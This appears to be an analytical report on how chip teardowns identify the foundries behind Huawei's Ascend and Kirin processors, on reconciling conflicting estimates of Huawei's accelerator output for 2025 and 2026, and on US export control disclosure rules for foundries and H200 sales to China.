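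A logic die's size can help identify the fab that made it, but it can also mislead. TechInsights measured Huawei's 2023 processor, the Kirin 9000s, at 107 mm², only 2% larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made before it stopped supplying Huawei. Size alone therefore couldn't rule out old TSMC stock. The floorplan (the arrangement of circuits on the die) could rule it out, because it includes processor cores that Huawei designed itself, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* notes.

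A floorplan identifies a chip's design but not the fab that made it. Tom's Hardware attributed the Ascend 910B in Kurnalsalts's photographs to SMIC. The photographs showed that the 910B was a new design, but TechInsights later found a 910B die that TSMC had made. Both foundries made 910B dies, so Tom's Hardware may still have been right about the photographed one.

### Measuring the transistors

To identify the process, the lab cuts slices thin enough for an electron microscope's beam to pass through. It needs slices in two perpendicular directions because the wires in adjacent layers run at right angles. The lab mainly measures pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next.

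Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, with a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The table gives their main results in nanometres, along with figures for SMIC's previous process, N+2. Some of the N+2 and N6 figures are calculated from the percentages and ratios they report.

| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
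| Gate pitch (transistor spacing) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of the next layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of the layer above (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |

Gate pitch puts N+3 in the same class as N6 but can't distinguish the two, because their gate pitches are equal. Transistor density adds little. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per mm² for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6, and the ratio of 1.05 is just the ratio of the cell heights (240 ÷ 228).

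The M1 wires are more distinctive. SMIC fits three of them into the width of two gates, while N6 has one per gate. But TSMC used the same 3:2 ratio on N7+, the process behind the original Ascend 910, and Samsung still uses it on some of its newest processes. A lab therefore has to compare several features, including transistor shape and contact placement, with those of chips whose origin it already knows.

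The size of a chip's memory cells is also better evidence of the class of process used than of which foundry made the chip. Ahmad and Wagner measured one type of on-chip memory cell (SRAM) at 0.0463 µm² and used that measurement to estimate the size of SMIC's densest type, at 0.0260 µm². That is close to the size of Samsung's 7 nm and 5 nm cells and slightly smaller than TSMC's N7 and N6 cells.

Examining only small samples of the die causes errors. Ahmad and Wagner measured the M2 pitch on the TSMC chip as about 43 nm instead of 40 nm, probably because the wires were sparse where they cut. That error is larger than the difference in M2 pitch between N+2 and N+3. They meant another cut to go through graphics logic, but it hit the memory beside it. They realised this only after a chemical analysis of the slice.

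Cross-sections also don't directly reveal which lithography machine the fab used. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they couldn't tell from the slices whether a given layer had used EUV. The case that SMIC made these chips without EUV therefore depends partly on knowing which machines it could buy.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
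| Package marking and date code | The product and when someone packaged it | The die may be much older |
| X-ray | Number, size and arrangement of dies | Dies from different foundries can look alike |
| Maker's marks on the die | Who made it | Not every die has readable marks |
| Die size and floorplan | Which design it is | More than one foundry may make similar versions |
| Pitches and memory-cell size | The class of process | Foundries have similar values |
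| Transistor shape, contacts and wiring together | A particular foundry's process | The lab needs a known chip to compare |

### SMIC's phone processors

TechInsights used both kinds of evidence on the Kirin 9000s, from Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The first measurements showed features too small for SMIC's 14 nm process and too large for a 5 nm one. Gate, fin and wire pitches then narrowed it to the 7 nm class. TechInsights linked the chip to SMIC through "various identifying features on the die", which its announcement didn't list. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, which describes a separate teardown, also attributes the chip to SMIC's N+2 process.

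Huawei and SMIC did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the finding, according to The Express Tribune.

The evidence for the Kirin 9030 is stronger because more of it is public. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from its structure and dimensions, and Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements six months later. Ahmad and Wagner's firm competes with TechInsights for customers, so neither firm has much reason to repeat the other's mistakes.

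### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

The 910B finding became public through a leak. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cites people familiar with an unpublished TechInsights report, who said TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. The firm declined to comment.

TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said that it had not produced chips through TSMC since the American rules against it took effect that year, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The last claim is doubtful, since Baidu alone had ordered more than 1,000 of them in 2023. But the first two statements could be literally true if another company had placed the orders with TSMC.

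In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained and analysed Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples".

According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC said that the 910C contained the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently. TSMC also said it had since stopped making and selling such chips. The article treats the teardown as confirmation that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile. That is plausible, but two dies of the same design can look identical even if the foundry made them years apart, so the evidence for the date is largely TSMC's own statement.

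Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. This doesn't contradict the teardown, because Samsung could legally sell HBM to other Chinese companies until the end of 2024, and examining a memory die doesn't show who bought it.

### From a die to Sophgo

When the 910B finding came out, it had a possible innocent explanation, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 cut-off. heise online's *Surprise* points to a Huawei laptop from late 2023 whose processors TSMC had made in 2020. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the restrictions.

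TSMC knows which customer ordered each design, so it could investigate further than an outside lab, which could have identified the foundry but not the customer. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) describes how TSMC alerted the US government after learning of the teardown. Reuters then reported that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. TSMC presumably found the match by comparing the die with designs on file.

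Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024). Reuters couldn't determine how the die got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's product. The match makes old stock a much less likely explanation, but it doesn't show who passed the dies on.

heise online argues that nobody could order such a chip without TSMC realising what it was making. That seems too strong. TSMC would have known that it was making a large processor, but a layout doesn't reveal whose product it will end up in, and a large processor is a normal thing for a chip designer to order.

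A teardown of a single die exposed a channel that, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, supplied Huawei with more than 2.9 million dies. The United States later tightened its rules for foundries. The finding also meant that estimators could no longer use Ascend shipments to infer SMIC's yield or capacity, because SMIC hadn't made all of the dies.

### No teardown of the Ascend 950 yet

Nobody seems to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, although Huawei launched the first version, the 950PR, in March 2026. The closest substitute is a set of timing tests on a working 950PR, reported in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). The tests measured how long each core took to read from the same series of memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two compute dies. This kind of test can show how many dies a chip has without opening the package,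 but it can't show who made them.

The memory is the biggest open question. Huawei describes it as its own HBM, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Epoch AI thinks it is probably more like the low-power memory in phones, partly because a purported image of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. An X-ray could show the actual distance, and marks on the memory dies might identify the maker.

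A teardown could also check which process was used to make a chip. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 isn't viable for data-centre AI chips because large dies would have low yields. Epoch believes Huawei uses N+3 for the 950 anyway, with dies of about 400 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. Cross-sections could show whether Epoch is right about the process, but not how many dies SMIC discarded.

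### What a few samples can show

A single TSMC die proves that at least one Ascend contained TSMC silicon. It says very little about how many did.

Suppose a fraction p of all Ascends contain dies from a second foundry. The chance that n randomly chosen chips all come from the first foundry is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the second foundry's share:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

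The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is poor for very small samples.

| Chips opened, all from one foundry | Exact upper bound on the other's share | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Bloomberg doesn't say how many 910Cs TechInsights examined. If TechInsights examined three, and half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, it would still have found only TSMC dies one time in eight. The teardown is therefore compatible with Patel and colleagues' view that both foundries supplied Ascend dies in 2025. Even if seven of ten random chips had TSMC dies, the 95% interval for TSMC's share would run from 35% to 93%.

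These figures assume that each chip is an independent draw, but chips from one server probably came from the same production batch. The usual correction is:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of chips per server and ρ is how strongly their origins are correlated, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, opening 40 chips from five servers gives about as much information as nine independent samples. If all 40 came from one foundry, the upper bound on the other foundry's share would be 29%, rather than the 7% for 40 independent samples. If Huawei tends to pair dies from the same foundry, the two dies inside a 910C shouldn't count as two independent samples either.

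Teardown samples aren't random. Anyone can buy a phone, and TechInsights had results on the Mate 60 Pro about a week after it went on sale. Huawei sells Ascends mainly in servers to Chinese companies, so a foreign lab has to work with whichever chips it can obtain. The 910B had appeared in servers by 2022, two years before the teardown became public. Particle.news reports that China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, which may have made access harder.

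The Kirin 9030 shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the Pro version but both Samsung and CXMT memory among the Pro Max phones they bought. A lab that opened only the Pro would have missed CXMT, the Chinese supplier.

Opening more chips doesn't remove this bias. Suppose half of all Ascends have TSMC dies, but those chips are older and four times as likely as the others to reach the resale market. A lab that bought its samples there would find TSMC dies in about 80% of them, however many it opened.

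## Reconciling conflicting shipment estimates

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 accelerators. More teardowns won't settle this disagreement, because they can identify who made a chip but not how many exist. Conflicting estimates often measure different things, so an estimator should work out what each one measures before deciding which to believe.

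### Comparing two estimates

1. Convert both figures to the same unit: dies, packages or H100-equivalents.
2. Match the periods. One figure may cover a fiscal year, or give the rate at the end of a year instead of the year's total.
3. Match the products. One figure may include cheaper cards or older models that the other leaves out.
4. Match the stage. A figure may describe what factories could make, what they made, what the company shipped, or what customers have installed.
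5. Compare the assumptions that are left, such as yields, prices, and one customer's share of a supplier's output.
6. Test each figure against the supply of logic dies, HBM and packaging.

Production and shipments are related by:

shipped = produced + opening stock − closing stock

A company can therefore ship more than it makes until its stock runs out. The limit on output is:

maximum output = packaging yield × the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per package, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, packages the assembly lines can handle)

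The dies and stacks in this formula include any left over from earlier years. If the inputs are right, any estimate above the limit is wrong, but an estimate below it may be wrong too.

### Worldwide totals for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates the designers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025. It thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Most other firms count chips, so the table shows Epoch's figures converted into packages. For Google, AMD and Nvidia's 2024 sales, the package counts are Epoch's revenue estimates divided by its prices.

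| Designer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.0 million (February 2024 to January 2025) | 4.5 million |
| Google | 1.2–2.8 million | 1.0–2.9 million |
| Amazon | 0.5–1.3 million | 1.1 million (Trainium2 only) |
| AMD | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.1–0.5 million (first three quarters) |
| Huawei | 0.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Cambricon | 0.03 million | 0.11 million |
| Total | 6.5–9.1 million | 7.6–9.9 million |

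Google's range is wide because each end assumes that it bought only one model, either the cheapest or the most expensive of that year.

Packaging figures provide a separate check on the revenue estimate of 4.0 million for Nvidia. De Vries-Gao's count of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2024 implies 3.6 million accelerators. JP Morgan's higher count implies up to 4.6 million, before subtracting any packaging failures. The revenue estimate falls between the two. The periods match closely, because chips packaged in calendar 2024 would have sold about eight weeks later.

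Amazon's 2024 total is much less certain. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips that year. Epoch thinks about 300,000 were Trainium2s, which would leave a million older chips, but a SemiAnalysis chart implies only about 200,000 older chips. Omdia's counting deployed chips rather than chips produced doesn't explain the gap, since the deployed count should normally be lower. But the older chips are worth only about 0.2 H100e each, so the missing 800,000 amount to 160,000 H100e, less than Epoch's estimate for Huawei's output that year.

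Epoch's own totals also need to cover the same period to be comparable. Its dataset totaled just over 15 million H100e in January 2026, but its methodology now gives about 20 million. Sales averaged more than 2.5 million H100e a quarter in 2025 and were probably higher by the end of the year, so one or two extra quarters of data could explain the increase.

### IDC's count for China

IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them and Huawei about 812,000. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* reports that AMD shipped 160,000.

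If IDC's count and Epoch's figures were both right, almost half of Nvidia's accelerators would have gone to China, which is very unlikely. Nvidia's main legal accelerator there was the H20, and Epoch puts H20 sales at $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, or about 400,000 chips. Later licensed sales and smuggling would add to this, but probably not another 1.8 million chips. IDC probably counts cheaper data-centre cards that Epoch leaves out. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted in its next report, which covers the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

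IDC's figures for Chinese companies look better. It gives Cambricon 116,000 cards, within about 1% of the 117,436 units in the company's annual report. (IDC may have used that report, so the match doesn't prove that its tracking is accurate.)

Estimates of market share differ even more. Bernstein, a brokerage, gave Nvidia and Huawei about 40% each of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC's counts put them at 55% and 20%. Both could be right if Bernstein measured revenue. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Equal revenue shares would mean Nvidia earned about the same from 2.2 million cards, or about $3,400 per card. That is less than a third of the H20's price, which would make sense if the count included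 many cheap cards.

### Huawei's output in 2025

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At or below 200,000 | Production capacity for Ascends |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other Ascends |
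| IDC | 812,000 | Shipments in China |

The three highest figures are not all independent. Epoch combined other analysts' work, giving the most weight to Patel and colleagues because they provided far more detail. IDC's count, published after the year ended, may be independent, but its method isn't public.

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. On 12 June 2025 he told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports.

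Kessler's limit for 2025 can't be a good estimate of Huawei's total shipments if IDC is even roughly right. The Standard reports IDC's estimate that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, so Huawei would have passed Kessler's limit for the whole year by the end of June, the month he gave it.

Revenue also supports the higher figures. Dividing $7.5 billion by 800,000 accelerators gives about $9,400 each, close to the $8,500 that Epoch calculates for Cambricon's main chip. Dividing the same revenue by 200,000 gives $37,500, about what Nvidia charges for a Blackwell. Some of the revenue may come from servers, but that could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

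The mix of 910Bs and 910Cs explains very little of the gap between Kessler's estimate and Patel and colleagues'. If Kessler's 200,000 packages were all 910Cs, they would contain 400,000 dies. Using those dies in Patel and colleagues' mix, which is mostly 910Cs, would raise the count only to about 221,000 packages. The mix matters more in comparing Bernstein with Patel and colleagues, because Bernstein's total is 13% lower in packages but 28% lower in dies.

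Distinguishing capacity from output at first makes the estimates harder to reconcile, because a company can't normally make more than its capacity. Huawei could ship more than its capacity only by using chips or parts made earlier.

### The TSMC die bank

Huawei had a large stock of such parts. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that it obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through Sophgo, on wafers worth about $500 million. As a rough check, if TSMC's defect density was 0.06 per cm², the figure implied for Nvidia's B200, each wafer held about 54 good dies, and Huawei would have needed about 54,000 wafers at $9,300 each. That price is plausible, given that Epoch puts the newer 5 nm wafers at $17,500.

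The House Select Committee on China (2025) refers to nearly three million "chips" made for the shell company. These must be dies, because each 910C contains two, so nearly three million 910Cs would contain almost six million dies.

Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates imply that Huawei used about 560,000 dies in 2024 and 1.46 million in 2025. At a packaging yield of 75%, it would have needed about 2.7 million dies over the two years. The die bank could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years, with about 200,000 dies left. Huawei may still have used dies from SMIC, but it could have made the 805,000 shipments in 2025 without them. The imported HBM stock was also large enough.

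Packaging capacity is harder to check, because Huawei doesn't publish it and outside estimates are scarce. The other two limits allow the higher shipment figures, but whether packaging does is unknown.

Kessler could have been right about SMIC even if Huawei shipped 800,000 accelerators, because TSMC could have made most of the dies. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. This is consistent with SMIC having made only a small share, though the samples weren't random.

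### What remains unexplained

Epoch's suggestion that the Commerce Department counted only fully Chinese-made chips doesn't fit well, because such chips would need Chinese HBM. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT was still a year away from making HBM in reasonable volume, so a strict count should have been close to zero. A count of chips with SMIC dies and memory from any source fits better, but Kessler's sentence doesn't exclude TSMC dies. He also told Congress that most or all of the 200,000 would go to companies in China, so he seems to have been describing finished chips.

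The die bank also doesn't resolve the disagreement about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 comes to about 2.5 million Ascend dies, many of which would be stored until memory was available. At a 35% die yield, that takes about 7,400 wafers a month, while making 200,000 finished 910Cs takes about 1,600. Both are well below even the lowest estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity, so choosing between them depends on knowing how many wafers went to phone processors, which neither SMIC nor Huawei discloses.

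In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Other reports had put Huawei's plan at 600,000.

Suppose "a few million" means three million. Making that many finished 910Cs would take about 24,000 wafers a month at a 35% die yield, which is possible if SMIC's capacity is as high as Patel and colleagues think. But it would also take 32 million HBM stacks at a 75% packaging yield, more than twice as many as China had imported in total. The figure therefore makes sense only as a forecast of logic capacity. Patel and colleagues had calculated that Huawei could make over five million in 2026 if memory were unlimited.

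The two official figures can't show how quickly Huawei's output was growing, because the June figure may have excluded TSMC's dies and the December one seems not to account for memory.

### Forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, while Epoch AI's median forecast for all Ascend chips is 1.5 million. Separating Epoch's figure by memory supply resolves the apparent contradiction.

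| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 280,000 | Imported HBM left at the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | 150,000 | Imported HBM that Huawei saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The forecasts nearly agree on the number of chips made with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch forecasts 240,000, and Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000–300,000. Epoch's chips hold less memory in total, about 23 million GB compared with 32 million to 38 million GB. This is because Epoch assumes 96 GB per 950DT, while Patel and colleagues count 910Cs, which have 128 GB each.

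This agreement depends on two assumptions about timing. Epoch treats SemiAnalysis's estimate of CXMT's HBM capacity, 30,000 wafers a month in 2026, as the rate at the end of the year. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator. Without these assumptions, Epoch's estimate of output from Chinese HBM would be four times as large, at about 960,000 950DTs.

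### The 950PR's memory

Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from the 950PR, which Epoch thinks uses something close to LPDDR, the slower memory found in phones. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory, but Huawei seems to have got around its limits by using it for only part of the work.

A language model answers a question in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation for each byte it reads from memory. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads its stored parameters. Slow memory therefore slows decode much more than prefill. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, with 128 GB of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. The 950DT has the same compute dies, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second.

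Epoch thinks the 950PR's memory may come from CXMT, which could make plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but very little HBM. Huawei says the memory is HBM. If it is, and it comes from Chinese makers, 750,000 950PRs would need 96 million GB, four times as much as Epoch expects Huawei's 950DTs to get from all Chinese HBM makers. Epoch's explanation seems more likely but isn't confirmed.

The 750,000 is also a reported Huawei production target, not Epoch's own estimate, so half of the 1.5 million total depends on Huawei's plan. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but if both figures reflect Huawei's planning, the match adds little support for the total.

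The estimate of 430,000 910Cs is also uncertain, because it depends on Huawei's HBM supply. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million imported HBM stacks and used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would supply 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses. The remainder would supply 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it received 90%. Epoch estimates the smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and describes the result as highly speculative.

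Logic die supply shouldn't be a constraint. At die yields of 35% for the 910C and 53% for the 950, and a packaging yield of 75%, all 1.5 million accelerators would take about 6,500 wafers a month, even if none used leftover TSMC dies.

### Checking the forecast against late-2026 reports

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC data in The Standard. That is about twice what Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support in a full year. To reach Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship another 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first.

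That is plausible. In 2025, Huawei shipped about 1.7 times as many accelerators in the second half as in the first, and the same ratio would give 1.54 million for 2026. A more cautious calculation starts with IDC's forecast that shipments of all accelerators in China will grow by 19% in 2026. If Huawei keeps its 28% share, it will ship about 1.35 million. Huawei's exports would add a little to either total.

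Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei sent customers samples of its new 950PR chip in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year, which suggests strong shipments in that half.

Low demand is unlikely to be limiting Huawei's shipments. In September, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company couldn't make enough chips even for China, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by 60% and blamed a shortage of components, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports. Shipments are a good guide to output during a shortage, but the shortage doesn't help decide between the output estimates of 1.2 million and 1.5 million.

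The estimate of 320,000 chips for the 950DT is probably the weakest part of Epoch's forecast. Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter, and Xu was still describing test results in September. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, at least half of Epoch's estimate, but some of those deliveries could come in 2027.

Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion for 2026 supports the same conclusion. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each, 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 1.18 million accelerators would then average about $4,700, half the 2025 average. If Huawei sold no 950DTs, those other accelerators would average about $10,200, much closer to the 2025 figure. So either the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch assumes, or Huawei expected to deliver few of them this year, or $12 billion is too low. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had received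 by the spring, before the latest price rise.

Installed systems give a rough lower limit for 910C shipments. Customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes" by September, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is a CloudMatrix system with 384 of the chips, together they contain at least 384,000. That is consistent with Patel and colleagues' estimate of about 700,000 for 2024 and 2025, since customers also use 910Cs in smaller servers.

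### Who benefits from high and low figures

A high estimate of Huawei's output helps Nvidia, which wants to sell more to China. If Huawei can already supply the market, export controls reduce Nvidia's sales without denying China much computing power. According to the Los Angeles Times, Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He now puts its share at zero, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in China in the first half of 2026.

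The "few million" estimate supported a similar decision. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that President Trump allowed H200 sales after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems. Trump approved the sales after a private meeting with Huang, who had lobbied for looser controls, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*.

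Supporters of the controls have a reason to prefer low output figures, which suggest that the controls work and that American chips would fill a gap in China's supply. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued in his letter to the Commerce Department that China might be unable to make the 910C at scale without TSMC. Kessler's figure also made his department's controls look effective, but he warned Congress against "a false sense of security".

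Patel and colleagues combined a high estimate of SMIC's capacity with a low forecast of finished Ascends, so they don't fall clearly on either side. Both estimates help their case for tighter controls, because a large gap between capacity and output makes HBM controls look effective and worth keeping. Their 2025 total nevertheless matches IDC's count, but their 2026 forecast was too low for Huawei as a whole.

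Huawei's interests vary with its audience. In June 2025, when Washington was considering further restrictions, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's chip achievements. In September 2026, when Huawei was trying to win over customers and software developers, Xu said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market should be larger than Nvidia's. He gave no data, and IDC's latest count puts Nvidia ahead.

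## What governments can require chipmakers to disclose

Chipmakers know their exact order sizes, stocks and spare capacity, which outsiders have to estimate. A government can demand some of these figures as a condition of allowing exports. The United States does so through a 2025 rule for foundries and a 2026 policy on selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Both can give officials exact figures for particular orders, but not a count of the world's AI chips. They are also unlikely to produce any figures from SMIC, where outside estimates are weakest.

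### Which chips the foundry rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set out the foundry rule in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. It found that some chips below that limit were still powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a smaller die, then have another company package it into a controlled chip.

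The 2025 rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip from a 16/14 nm or newer process, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The main threshold for control is a total processing performance of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's performance is below the thresholds.
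2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the package has few enough transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

The original rule lists 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent company. Other companies qualify as authorised designers if they are based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no Chinese parent and agree to supply information. The rule also lists 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung and ASE.

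A package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule gives no higher limit for 2028.) The standard calculation for each die is:

transistor count = die area × transistor density of the process

Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 107.7 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N6 process. At that density, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors with 279 mm² of logic. A 140 mm² phone processor would count as 15 billion and pass. A die the size of the Ascend 910B's would count as 72 billion. Two 250 mm² dies would count as 27 billion each, but a package containing both would exceed the limit because the manufacturer has to add up all the advanced logic dies in a package.

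The calculation can greatly overstate a chip's transistor count, because it assumes that the whole die is as dense as the process allows. For a borderline chip, the foundry can get a more accurate count by running software on the design file. But BIS says that contracts may prohibit foundries from analysing these files, so trade secrecy could prevent a more accurate count when the calculation is inconclusive.

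### What foundries report about customers

Each quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold to each authorised designer, and how many. It must also complete a vetting form with 21 questions, including whether the customer lacks a website, is ordering too many chips for a company of its size, or is paying more than the market price. If the answer to any question is yes and the foundry can't resolve the concern, it must investigate before going ahead.

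A count of chips by customer and product would be much better than an estimate based on revenue and a guessed price. However, BIS designed the reports that foundries file with it to find suspicious customers, not to measure supply. Foundries can leave approved designers out, so the reports probably omit most of the AI chips that TSMC makes.

The rule was still in force in April 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed a deadline in it. Designers in friendly countries were due to lose automatic authorised status on 13 April. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications for approved status. After that, designers will count as authorised only if they have applied, and only for 180 days. Successful applicants drop out of the quarterly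 reports, which may therefore cover few companies by the second half of 2027.

The April notice doesn't mention any violations or penalties, but the rule does seem to have changed what companies do. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders that customers had packaged in China, even when approved companies did the packaging.

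### Testing the H200 supply condition

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that the exports won't delay any US order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users.

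A separate condition caps exports of each product to China at half of what the applicant has shipped for use in the United States since launch, measured by total processing performance. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow China to buy just under 1 million H200s. If this cap sets that limit, American users had received almost 2 million H200s.

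As IFP pointed out, the rule gives no method for judging diversion. A proper test would need at least these figures:

| Figure | Who knows it | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| H200s in stock | Nvidia | Reuters' report of about 700,000 at the end of 2025 |
| H200s shipped for use in the United States | Nvidia, though server makers may know more about where they went | The almost 2 million implied by Tang and Tran |
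| Unfilled US orders and normal lead times | Nvidia and its customers | Company statements about demand |
| Wafers, packaging and memory per H200 | Nvidia and its suppliers | Epoch's components model |
| Spare packaging and memory capacity | TSMC and the memory makers | Epoch's estimates up to the end of 2025 |

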